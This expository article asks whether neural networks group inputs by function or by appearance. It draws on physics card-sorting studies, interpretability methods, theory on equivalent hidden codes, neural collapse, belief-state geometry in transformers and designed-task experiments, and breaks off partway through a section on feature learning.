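# Do neural networks group things by function or by appearance?

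## What it means to group things by function or by appearance

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the outputs fit the examples. Each layer of a trained network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into a list of numbers called activations, which later layers work from. If two inputs have nearly the same activations, later layers treat them in nearly the same way. In this sense every network groups things, and one can ask what it groups them by. A mug shaped like a cow, for example, looks like a cow but is used for drinking coffee. A network that places it near cows is grouping by appearance, while one that places it near ordinary mugs is grouping by something else, perhaps by what mugs are for.

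*The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with nine sets of three pictures. Each set showed an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, such as a cow, a mug and a cow mug. The lookalike matched the object in identity, size and use, but the animal in appearance. People's similarity judgements and two image networks mostly separated the animals from both kinds of object, while activity in the visual cortex grouped the lookalikes with the animals.

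### Sorting physics problems

The same choice arises with text. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The problems, typed on cards, came from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters. They asked both groups to sort the cards by how they would solve the problems, without pencil or paper, so nobody could work out the answers. Everyone then sorted the cards a second time and explained the piles.

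The experts made 8.4 piles on average and the novices 8.6, and both groups reproduced their piles closely on the second round, but they sorted the problems differently. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two problems about blocks on an inclined plane. Six of the eight experts put together two problems with different objects, different wording and equations that looked different, because conservation of energy solves both. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds a problem against 30, which would make sense if finding the principle takes more work than noticing the objects.

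Chi and colleagues called the objects, literal physics terms and physical arrangement in a problem its surface structure, and the law that solves it its deep structure. For a second study, they wrote 20 problems in which surface and deep structure varied roughly independently. One pair describes a man lowering himself on a rope over a pulley, in identical words until the final question. One version asks for the tension on the rope, which is a problem about forces, and the other asks for the speed at which he lands, which is a problem about energy. A novice sorted the set by springs, inclined planes and hanging blocks. He also made a "conservation of energy" pile out of two problems that mentioned energy but mainly relied on the conservation of momentum. A graduate student sorted the problems by three laws and misplaced four of them. A fourth-year undergraduate combined the two approaches,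 with groups such as force problems with springs. This evidence is thin because Chi and colleagues reported only one sorter at each level, plus a professor who had already spent time thinking about how to solve the problems.

In a smaller exercise in the same work, eight novices and eight experts (graduate students) circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices', so the experts did not have better clues. They worked out from "dropped" and "height" that they could solve the problem by comparing the energies before and after. People and networks that group things by function still have to start from surface features, because those are the only input they get.

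Researchers have had trouble repeating the famous 1981 study. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, report from an informal survey of their field that attempts fail more often than not and that the failures go unpublished. When they gave 50 problems to 18 professors and 23 novices, the largest source of variation between sorters was whether they preferred a few big piles or many small ones, and expertise was the second largest. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, tested 403 students, 109 of them on a set that included the seven original problems still known. For those seven problems, 19 per cent of the 109 students made a pile for inclined planes, compared with half of the 1981 novices. A pile for energy principles was made by 31 per cent of the new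 students and none of the 1981 novices. Mason and Singh suspect that the original volunteers had finished their course and forgotten some of it. Other replications, which *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) reviews, found that more advanced novices mixed deep and surface structure.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the textbook version. People with more training can sort by principle, beginners do it less reliably, and the line between them depends a good deal on which problems the researcher picks. Everyone had been told to sort by solution, so the piles show what people can do on request but not what they notice unprompted. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) describes an informal trial in which a physics lecturer gave GPT-5 Thinking, a language model from OpenAI, 60 of his old exam questions with the 1981 instruction.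 The model grouped them by topic and solution, very differently from the novice pattern. This result likewise shows how the model answers an explicit request, but not how its activations group the same questions when nobody asks for a sort.

### Four meanings of "function"

The mug and the rope problem illustrate two senses of "function". A mug's function is what people use it for, while the rope problem belongs with other energy problems because of the answer it calls for. Research on networks adds two more senses, and a result about any one of the four leaves questions about the other three mostly open.

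A *use category* is a group of things that have the same purpose or that people can use in the same way, such as tools, food or drinking vessels. Psychologists also use the term *affordances* for the actions that an object or scene makes possible for an agent. Climbing, for example, is an affordance of a ladder. Things with the same use can have different shapes. A glass, a paper cup and a cow-shaped mug are all for drinking.

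A *task category* is a group of inputs for which the training objective requires the same output. If a network is trained to sort photographs of kitchenware by colour, a red mug and a red colander belong to one task category and a white mug belongs to another, even though the two mugs have the same use. Here the task category is defined by appearance, so a network that groups by what the task requires would also be grouping by appearance.

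*Causal role* is a property of parts of a network, whereas use and task are properties of inputs. A feature (roughly, a detectable component of the activations) has a causal role in the sense that it affects later computation and the output. This role can differ from what the texts that activate the feature suggest. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from small language models. Several features seemed to carry the grammatical number of a noun, singular or plural, through sentences with relative clauses, but the texts that most strongly activated many of them suggested something more specific. Someone who saw only those texts would have misidentified the role, or at least described it too narrowly.

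*Selected function* is the effect for which natural selection, learning or training kept a trait or a feature. A heart makes a noise that doctors find useful, but hearts exist because they pump blood. A feature in a network can also have effects it was not kept for. On inputs unlike anything in training, the feature may have a causal role because it changes the output, but training cannot have kept it for an effect that never occurred during training. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that some philosophers base an account of meaning on selected function, in which a concept refers to whatever made acting on the concept successful.

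### Kind is a further possibility

Evidence that a network does not group things by appearance doesn't show that it groups them by function, because it could be grouping them by kind. Groups defined by kind, such as animal, skunk or mug, are called taxonomic categories, and they need not match either appearance or function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that children reliably say an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. Things of different kinds can also have the same use. A horse and a tractor can both pull a plough, and a hollowed coconut can hold a drink, though people don't call it a mug.

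The cow mug is therefore weaker evidence about function than it first seems, because it shares a kind and a name with the ordinary mug as well as a use. A network trained to name objects might group the two together even if nothing inside it related to drinking. Bracci and colleagues framed their question as one about living things versus objects, which is a distinction of kind.

Grouping by appearance can also look like grouping by kind. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* tested taxonomy separately from visual resemblance. According to its analysis, the visual cortex arranges animals by how closely their faces and bodies resemble a human's, although the arrangement had appeared to follow a taxonomic scale.

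### What counts as surface

Surface similarity means likeness in the input itself. For an image model, the input is a grid of pixel values, so surface similarity includes likeness in shape, colour, texture, background and lighting. The cow mug and the cow have similar shapes and markings, which an image model can detect from the pixels alone.

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two texts are therefore alike on the surface when they share words, have similar word order, or use the same layout or language. The two rope problems are near-duplicates by this measure. Two energy problems, one with a spring and one with a ramp, may share little beyond "block" and "the". A text's surface doesn't include the look of the things it describes. A model that represents "coin" and "plate" as alike because both are round is using a fact about the world beyond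 the words themselves, even though that fact concerns appearance.

For the same reason, the 1981 terms do not carry over unchanged to language models. The novices treated a merry-go-round and a rotating disc as the same sort of object, and Chi and colleagues counted that as surface structure. For a language model, the same match would go beyond the surface, since the two phrases have no word in common. Claims that a model is "stuck on surface features" can mean that it matches words or that it matches the objects in the story, and matching objects is considerably more sophisticated.

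### The measuring tools

Most of the evidence about what happens inside networks comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. The field's basic unit is the *feature*, which is a direction, neuron or learned unit in the activations that responds to some property of the input. Researchers first studied single neurons, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and researchers turned to directions, which spread over many neurons. If **a** is the list of activations in a layer and **v** is a list of the same length that picks out a direction, the feature's strength on a given input is the dot product **v**·**a**, the sum of the products of matching entries. Identifying a feature does not by itself answer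 a question about the network. The tools described below either find features or test them.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. To probe for "people drink from this", the researcher records the activations **a** for many labelled pictures and fits weights **w** and an offset *b* so that **w**·**a** + *b* is positive for drinking vessels and negative for everything else. The researcher then checks whether the probe also works on new pictures. This tests whether the information is present in an easily readable form. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the property, and if every vessel in the pictures is mug-shaped, the probe may be reading the shape instead.

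*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two systems that have no parts in common, such as a brain and a network. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both and fills in, for each system, a table of distances between every pair of stimuli; a usual distance is one minus the correlation between the two activation patterns. The correlation between the two tables then measures how far the systems agree about what is like what. A table can also come from a hypothesis, and the lookalike experiment shows how this works. Its 27 pictures make 351 pairs:

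- In 108 pairs both pictures belong to the same group (two animals, say), and appearance and animacy both predict likeness.
- In 81 pairs an animal meets an ordinary object, and both hypotheses predict a difference.
- In 81 pairs an animal meets a lookalike, and only appearance predicts likeness.
- In 81 pairs an object meets a lookalike, and only animacy predicts likeness.

The last two groups lower the correlation between the hypothesis tables to 0.07, so a brain or a network can match one table without matching the other. RSA shows which grouping dominates across the activations as a whole, but not whether anything downstream depends on it.

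A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few active units out of a large learned set, without needing a list of properties in advance. In the common form, the SAE turns **a** into unit strengths **f** = ReLU(W**a** + **b**), where W and **b** are learned and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. It then rebuilds **a** as a sum of learned directions weighted by **f**. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the size of **f**, which keeps most units at zero on any one input. Researchers then look at what activates each unit to see which recurring ingredients the activations seem to have. The groupings they find depend on the size of the learned set, which the researcher chooses. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives a toy case in which a network represents coloured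 shapes using six ingredients, three colours and three shapes. An SAE with more units than it needs learns nine, one for each combination, and a still larger SAE could learn one unit for every data point.

*Ablation* removes an activation, or replaces it with something uninformative such as its average over many inputs, to test whether the network needs it for a given behaviour. *Steering* adds a feature's direction **v** to the activations, so that **a** becomes **a** + α**v** for some strength α. This tests whether more of the feature is enough to shift the behaviour, and which way. Both methods give evidence about causal role, while probes, RSA and SAEs give evidence about how inputs group. Selected function is harder to establish because it depends on what training rewarded, which measurements of the finished network cannot show.

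### Property of the input or step in a computation?

Researchers disagree about what a feature is, and the disagreement affects how they look for function. In older machine learning, the word meant an attribute of the data, such as a column in a spreadsheet. In interpretability, it may mean a neuron, a direction or a node in a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a computation). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis, not only to loose wording. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) defines a feature as a unit of an SAE. A "Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean either the bridge in the input or the direction that responds to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) proposes calling the direction the vehicle and the bridge the content, which lets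 people ask separately what a network represents and where.

If a feature is a property of the input, then a list of the inputs that activate it describes it well, and grouping by use would show up as a feature that activates on drinking vessels of every shape. The DeepMind researcher grants that many directions track simple properties of the input, for which there is plenty of evidence. But he objects that some of a network's variables may have no counterpart in the input. An ordinary program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which matters to the program but corresponds to nothing in the data, so nobody could work out its meaning from a list of inputs. On this view, a feature's meaning is its use within the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes roughly a middle position: a feature corresponds to a concept that people can understand, and raising or suppressing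 the feature should change the behaviour associated with that concept. This requires evidence of both what activates the feature and what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats units, steerable directions and circuits as compatible descriptions at different scales. That seems right, but a researcher who has only looked at what activates a feature still has no evidence of its causal role.

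### The minimum design of a fair test

In ordinary data appearance and function travel together. Most things that look like mugs are mugs, and a network that follows either one will produce much the same groups. A fair test needs stimuli in which the two vary independently, and the smallest such set has four cells. Physics problems fill them easily:

| | Function: Newton's second law solves it | Function: conservation of energy solves it |
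|---|---|---|
| **Appearance: a rope and a pulley** | A man lowers himself on a rope over a pulley. What is the tension? | The same man lowers himself on the same rope. How fast does he land? |
| **Appearance: a block and a spring** | A block hangs at rest from a spring. How far does the spring stretch? | A block falls onto a spring. How far does the spring compress? |

Grouping by appearance puts together the two problems in each row, and grouping by function puts together the two in each column. With only the top left and bottom right cells, the objects and the law would always change together, so no analysis could separate their effects. Each cell also needs several different problems, because with only one, a quirk of its wording could be mistaken for a result.

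Comparing distances directly is not quite enough, because the result depends on how large a change in appearance the researcher chose. For example, the two pulley problems share nearly all their words, while the pulley and spring problems share few. A language model's activations may well differ more between the rows than between the columns and still clearly encode the law. A better test is whether each factor explains part of the distances when the other is held constant. With objects, the design also has to control for kind, for instance by including things that people drink from but do not call mugs.

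Bracci and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of what a thing is and what it looks like: animals that look like animals, objects that look like objects, and objects that look like animals. They included no animals that look like objects, such as stick insects, which look like twigs. The lookalikes were therefore also the only odd items in the set, and people took longer to respond to them in both scanner tasks. An effect of oddness would be hard to tell from an effect of appearance.

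With text, it is possible to cross appearance and function completely, pairing every surface feature with every underlying law. Wolf and colleagues recount Henry Veldhuis's attempt to verify the 1981 study this way. He wrote one set of 16 problems that paired four surface features with four laws, and another set with two of each. He gave these, along with two sets of ordinary textbook problems, to 94 introductory students, 5 intermediate students and 20 professors. The professors sorted the crossed sets by principle, while the students sorted them in a more complicated way. He could draw no conclusion from the ordinary sets. The crossed design shows whether people sort by appearance or function when the two conflict, but it doesn't measure how often they conflict in ordinary material.

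## What training should lead a network to represent

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A feature inside the network therefore affects the loss only by changing the outputs. If two inputs have the same correct answer, a network can give them identical activations without raising the loss.

This argument supports grouping by task category. It supports grouping by use only where the required outputs happen to follow use. It also shows only that a network may merge such inputs, not that it will.

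### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose a network has four possible inputs. The correct output is +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. A and C are red while B and D are blue, so colour varies independently of the answer. The network has one hidden layer of two units, and its output is simply the activation of the first unit. Two different sets of hidden activations solve the task:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
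|---|---|---|
| A (red, answer +1) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| B (blue, answer +1) | (1, 0) | (1, −3) |
| C (red, answer −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 3) |
| D (blue, answer −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −3) |
| Distance from A to B (same answer) | 0 | 6 |
| Distance from A to C (same colour) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squared first-layer weights | 4 | 40 |

The two codes give identical outputs, and a probe for the answer is perfect on both. But someone comparing distances, as in representational similarity analysis (RSA), would conclude that code 1 groups the inputs by answer and code 2 groups them by colour. A probe for colour would succeed on code 2 and fail on code 1, where the red and blue inputs have the same activations.

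Training on the answers alone does not turn code 2 into code 1. The second unit has no weight in the output, so changing its activation does not change the loss, and once all four answers are right, there is no error left to correct.

A penalty on large weights, usually called weight decay, changes this. Many training procedures include one. Suppose the network has four input lines and each input switches on a different one (a "one-hot" encoding). The weights leaving a line then equal the hidden activations for that input. Their squares sum to 4 × 1² = 4 in code 1 and 4 × (1² + 3²) = 40 in code 2, while the output weights are the same in both, so the penalty favours code 1. If training starts from code 2, the penalty shrinks the second unit's weights a little at every step, and the task does not push them back up.

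Code 1 does not quite minimize the total over both layers either. Shrinking its hidden activations to about ±0.71 and raising the output weight to about 1.41 lowers that total from 5 to 4. This changes the code's scale but not its grouping.

### Many codes for the same function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general version of this problem for two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁**x**, where **x** is the input, W₁**x** is the hidden code and W₂ maps that code to the output. By "function" they mean the mapping from inputs to outputs, which is closest to the task sense of the word. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden code but leaves every output the same.

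Researchers have described the full set of weights that reach the lowest possible error, for any training data and regardless of how the network learned them. The weights can vary enormously without raising the error. In one demonstration, a network had to place items in a hierarchy, and the researchers found an optimal solution whose hidden codes, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarities between those codes were unrelated to the hierarchy.

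Two kinds of penalty remove most of the freedom in the hidden code. One minimises the squared size of both weight matrices, and the other minimises the squared size of the hidden activations and the output weights. Under either penalty, the hidden code can vary only by rotation and reflection, so the training data fully determine which inputs have similar codes. The formulas also imply that, on the training inputs, the hidden code is a fixed linear function of the network's output. Any two training inputs with the same output must therefore have the same code, which the task alone allows but does not require.

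Appearance can still influence how far apart the hidden codes are for inputs that need *different* answers. In the hierarchy task, minimising the hidden activations produced similarities that followed the hierarchy, while minimising the weights produced a mixture of the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. This happens because strong inputs need only small weights. In the simplest case, if the inputs differ four times as much along one relevant direction as along another, but the required outputs differ equally, the minimum-weight network spreads its hidden codes twice as far along the first direction.

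Braun and colleagues also asked what advantage could lead a brain or a network to a task-specific code. Noise in the weights favours such a code. If each output weight has a random error with variance σ², the expected squared error this causes in the output is σ² times the squared length of the hidden code, which is σ² for code 1 and 10σ² for code 2. They proved that, with suitably scaled noise in both layers, the only optimal solutions are those with minimal hidden activations and output weights. Noise in the inputs and performance on new data don't favour either code, because the effect of input noise and the performance both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for codes 1 and 2.

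The proofs cover linear networks, but nonlinear networks have the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights, and its hidden code grouped the images by digit. They then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. In another test they added units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weight, like the second unit of code 2. This left the outputs exactly the same but made noise in the weights more damaging.

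This is a serious problem for anyone who infers function from distances. When Braun and colleagues moved step by step through the solutions to one task, the RSA correlation between codes for the same function drifted unpredictably, unless both codes came from minimum-norm solutions. A low RSA score between a brain and a network is therefore poor evidence that they compute different things. The analysis also doesn't show which solutions training reaches. Braun and colleagues cite other work suggesting that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards low-norm solutions even without an explicit penalty, but experiments need to establish whether it does.

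### Neural collapse in image classifiers

Measurements of trained image classifiers suggest that they often end up with something like code 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven standard image datasets, using three families of architecture and many learning rates. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. During this terminal phase the error is close to zero, but the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. Four things happened in the last layer before the output, which they called neural collapse:

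- The activations for training images of the same class converged on the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal length and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1).
- The output weights for each class came to point in the same direction as its average.
- The network's choice came to match a simple rule: pick the class with the nearest average.

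With two classes, the cosine is −1, so the averages point in opposite directions, and code 1 is an exact case of neural collapse. With ten classes, the angle between any two averages is about 96 degrees.

The training conditions favoured merging. Every class had the same number of images, the images stayed the same on every pass, and training used weight decay, the penalty that favours code 1 over code 2.

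A fully collapsed network groups things only by task category, not by appearance or anything else. Its class averages are all equally far apart, so it would place mugs no closer to glasses than to cows, even though people drink from both mugs and glasses.

The evidence for the first of the four properties also falls short of its definition, which requires variation within a class to vanish in every direction. Papyan and colleagues plotted tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, which compares variation within classes (Σ_W) with variation between class averages (Σ_B), but only in the directions in which the averages differ. In code 2 the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and all the variation within each class lies along the second unit. The plotted quantity would be zero even though the code has not collapsed, and code 2 also has the other three properties. With ten classes, the averages differ along at most nine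 directions, however many units the layer has. The measurements therefore show only that differences within a class disappear from the directions that decide the label. Weight decay gives some reason to expect little variation in the other directions, but the plots can't confirm this.

Later work has narrowed the finding in other ways. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard network collapsed on its training images but not on test images, and that in several settings more collapse went with worse performance on test images and on new tasks. The second result makes sense if collapse discards differences that a new task needs. In the original experiments, test accuracy rose during the terminal phase by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet, the largest dataset, it fell for two of the three networks, in one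 case from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a matter of degree that begins before the terminal phase. A recent review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), places it in discriminative models, especially classifiers, so the finding does not cover networks that generate text. Measurements of the last layer also do not establish what earlier layers group together.

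### Stretching the space near a boundary

Neural collapse concerns training images with definite labels. Many inputs are ambiguous, such as a picture halfway between a cat and a dog, and the best answer for these is a probability. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, worked out how a good classifier should handle them.

They started with the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use and which is low when the network assigns high probability to the correct category. They showed that this loss, averaged over all possible data, is the sum of a constant and two other terms. The *coding cost* is the information about the category that is in the input but missing from the activations. The *decoding cost* measures how far the output falls short of the best possible estimate from the activations. Lowering the loss therefore means preserving information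 about the category in the activations and reading it out well. Other information in the activations does not affect the loss.

Both codes preserve the whole bit of information about the answer. If the four inputs are equally likely, code 1 contains one bit about which input came in and code 2 contains two, but the loss doesn't penalize the extra bit, so it doesn't favour either code. The information bottleneck of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, an older approach that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compare with theirs, does penalize information about the input, so it would favour code 1.

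To get from information to distances, they assumed that the variation relevant to the category lies along a few dimensions, and that the layer has many units with little noise. If there is one such dimension *x*, for example the position of a picture on a scale from cat to dog, the information about the category Y in the activations R is approximately

I(Y; R) = I(Y; X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx.

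The first term on the right is the information that *x* itself contains about the category. F_cat and F_code are both Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a set of probabilities is to a small change in *x*. F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x), summed over the categories *y*. It is large where a small change in the picture greatly changes the chance that it shows a dog. F_code is large where a small change in the picture clearly changes the activations. To lose as little information as possible, the network should make F_code large where F_cat is large, which is usually near the boundary between categories.

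If the log-odds of "dog" rise at a constant rate along the scale, F_cat is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of "dog". This product is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.0475 where the picture is 95 per cent likely to be a dog, so F_cat is about five times as large at the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that, under one natural constraint on the total information, the best F_code equals F_cat. Since distances follow the square root of Fisher information, the same small change to the picture would then move the activations about 2.3 times as far at the boundary as at the 95 per cent point. People and other animals show a corresponding effect, which psychologists call categorical perception. They tell two stimuli apart more easily across a category boundary than within a category.

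Compressing the middle of a category helps only when the network's precision is limited. In the formula, greater precision never hurts, so a network with unlimited precision could keep fine distinctions everywhere.

The derivation also assumes that the categories overlap and that the network has adapted to the whole distribution of data, not just to a finite sample. When some categories are more spread out than others, the stretching should be greatest slightly to one side of the boundary. In numerical tests on artificial categories and handwritten digits, the two kinds of Fisher information came to match after training and roughly followed the boundaries.

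In the theory, two inputs have "the same answer" only if they call for the same probabilities. A clear picture of a dog and an unclear one may both get the label "dog", but they call for different probabilities, so a good classifier has to distinguish them.

### Histories with the same future

Language models predict a sequence one token after another, so the correct answer for a given text includes everything likely to follow it. A toy example shows what such a predictor should group together. A source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats these three steps endlessly. A reader who starts partway through has to work out which step comes next.

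| History | What comes next |
|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 0, then 1, then a random digit |
| 0 1 1 | 0, then 1, then a random digit |
| 1 0 0 | 1, then a random digit, then 0 |

The first two histories end in different digits but have the same future, because the last digit was the random one. The third has a different future from the first, even though it contains the same digits and ends in the same digit. A predictor can therefore treat the first two as the same but must distinguish them from the third.

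The source is a simple hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each move. A reader's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If the row of numbers η holds the current beliefs, and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of each move that emits the symbol *x*, then seeing *x* changes the beliefs to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

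where **1** is a column of ones. In words, the reader weighs each possible move by how well it fits the new symbol and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Predicting only the next symbol still requires information about which symbols are likely later. After "1 0" the toy source is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1, and after "0 1" it is about to emit the random digit, so the next digit has even odds in both cases. But if that digit is 0, the one after it is certain to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that had merged the two histories could not recover this difference.

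In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, keep track of belief states. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from known hidden Markov models. They then fitted a linear map to predict the correct belief states from the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to.

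For a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The linear map recovered this pattern from the 64 activations of the final layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the map also worked on inputs that the researchers had not used to fit it. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

That source can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only the odds for the next symbol, because the two have nearly the same geometry. A second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, can separate them. It leads to 36 distinct belief states, many with identical odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely matched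 distances between next-symbol odds (R² = 0.31). The belief states could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. This fits the theory, because the final layer needs to provide only the next symbol and can drop distinctions that matter only for later symbols.

As with the two codes, the theory requires less than the experiments found. To predict as well as possible, a network must keep apart histories with different futures, but it need not merge histories with the same future or store beliefs in a linearly readable form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. The theorem behind their prediction covers recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward, so for transformers the prediction was a hypothesis. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether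 the network uses the belief states to make its predictions.

### Belief states in larger models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Most of these processes were newly designed, so the language models had to infer them from the prompt. After several thousand letters, their predictions settled close to the best possible ones. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

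Part of that score probably reflects general structure in the activations. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it. But for two of the three families of processes where different beliefs can give the same next-letter odds, the activations contained information about beliefs that the odds could not explain. For the third family, the result varied with the settings.

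To test whether the belief represented in the activations affects the models' predictions, Balcells and colleagues replaced it with one from a different history. The predictions shifted towards what the new belief implied, while a randomly chosen belief did not shift them towards the same target. The odds of the next letter are a linear function of the belief, so this shows that something in the belief representation affects the next prediction. It is still unclear whether the additional information about the distant future affects later predictions.

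Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody can write down its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addressed this by adding a known hidden state. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. From one token to the next, the active direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained from scratch on the text learned to track which direction was active, with an R² of 0.49 against an ideal observer's beliefs.

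A control model, trained on text with the same eight directions but with jumps from each to any of the other seven, scored 0.41. Most of the first model's score therefore came from recognising the traces of each direction, and the rest from knowing the order in which the directions followed one another. The first model also arranged the eight states in a ring, in the correct one of 2,520 possible orders, but the ring accounted for only 38 per cent of the differences between the states' average activations. Jerpelea suggests that the ring was not dominant because most of the residual stream carries ordinary features of language.

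### When the answer is itself a word

An image classifier can ignore a mug's colour if the label is "mug" either way. A language model can rarely ignore wording so completely, because it has to produce words. Its task categories are groups of texts with the same continuations, and a continuation includes spelling, grammar, punctuation and style as well as meaning.

The sentences "The colour of the car was red" and "The color of the car was red" mean the same thing, and the next few words may well be the same too. But later on, the first text is more likely to contain "favourite" and the second "favorite". A model that predicts both texts well must therefore remember which spelling it has seen, according to the argument from belief states. This applies more strongly to a question in English and its French translation. The correct answers have the same meaning, but a model that represented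 the two questions identically could not tell which language to answer in.

Almost any difference in wording helps predict the text that follows. Even a typing error makes further typing errors more likely. A language model that separates two texts with the same meaning may therefore still be grouping by function, at least in the task sense, because it may be keeping information that its training objective requires.

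The model can still represent what the texts share. It could encode meaning in one set of directions and wording in another, so that each can vary independently. Jerpelea describes follow-up work by Shai's group in which transformers trained on several hidden processes at once kept their beliefs about each process in a separate, nearly perpendicular set of directions. The requirement to predict well does not determine whether meaning or wording contributes more to the overall distance between two texts.

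A language model needs to represent both kinds of similarity to write out solutions to the physics problems. Given two energy problems, one with a spring and one with a ramp, it needs to represent the law they share and also which one involves the spring, because the objects that distracted the novices in 1981 are part of the answer it has to produce.

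## Experiments with networks trained on designed tasks

Researchers who build their own dataset decide which properties of an input help with the task. In images, for example, they can make colour useless, useful, or exactly as useful as shape. In most of these experiments, "function" means task category.

### When two properties give the same answer

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each showing an object in one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, to name one of these properties. They then tested which of the three properties probes fitted to the upper layers could decode. The test images always contained shapes, textures or colours missing from the training images, so memorising combinations would not help.

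Even before training, when the weights were still random, probes could read colour, shape and texture well above chance, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training made the property the network had to name easier to read and the other two harder, though rarely impossible. These networks therefore only partly merged inputs that had the same answer.

In another set of images, each shape always had the same colour, so a network could get every label right from either property. After training, colour was almost perfectly readable and shape much less so. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was harder to read than it had been before training. When shape and texture predicted the label equally well, shape was easier to read after training. Usefulness can't explain either result, because the two properties were equally useful. In both cases, the property that was easier to read after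 training had also been easier to read before it, when the network's weights were random.

A network can rely on an easy property even when a harder one predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list contained an easy property, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half a hard one, which depends on how several digits combine. The hard property matched the label 90 per cent of the time. When the easy one matched it 80 per cent of the time, a small network already relied more on the easy one. The training set had only 256 examples, and with more data the easy property might well have had to match the label more often before the network preferred it. Probes could recover the hard property only when the network was using it, but they could recover the easy one fairly well even when it didn't help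 predict the label.

When colour predicts every training label, grouping images by appearance also groups them by task. The two groupings differ only on new images where colour and shape indicate different labels. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a property that predicts the labels in training but not in such new images.

### Equal use, unequal shares

When two properties predict the same label, a network needs only one of them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) avoided this by giving each property its own output. In the simplest experiment, the input was again a list of 32 zeros and ones. The network had to report the value of one digit (easy) and whether the sum of four others was odd (hard). The other 27 digits were noise. After training, the network reported both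 correctly on new inputs, so it needed both equally.

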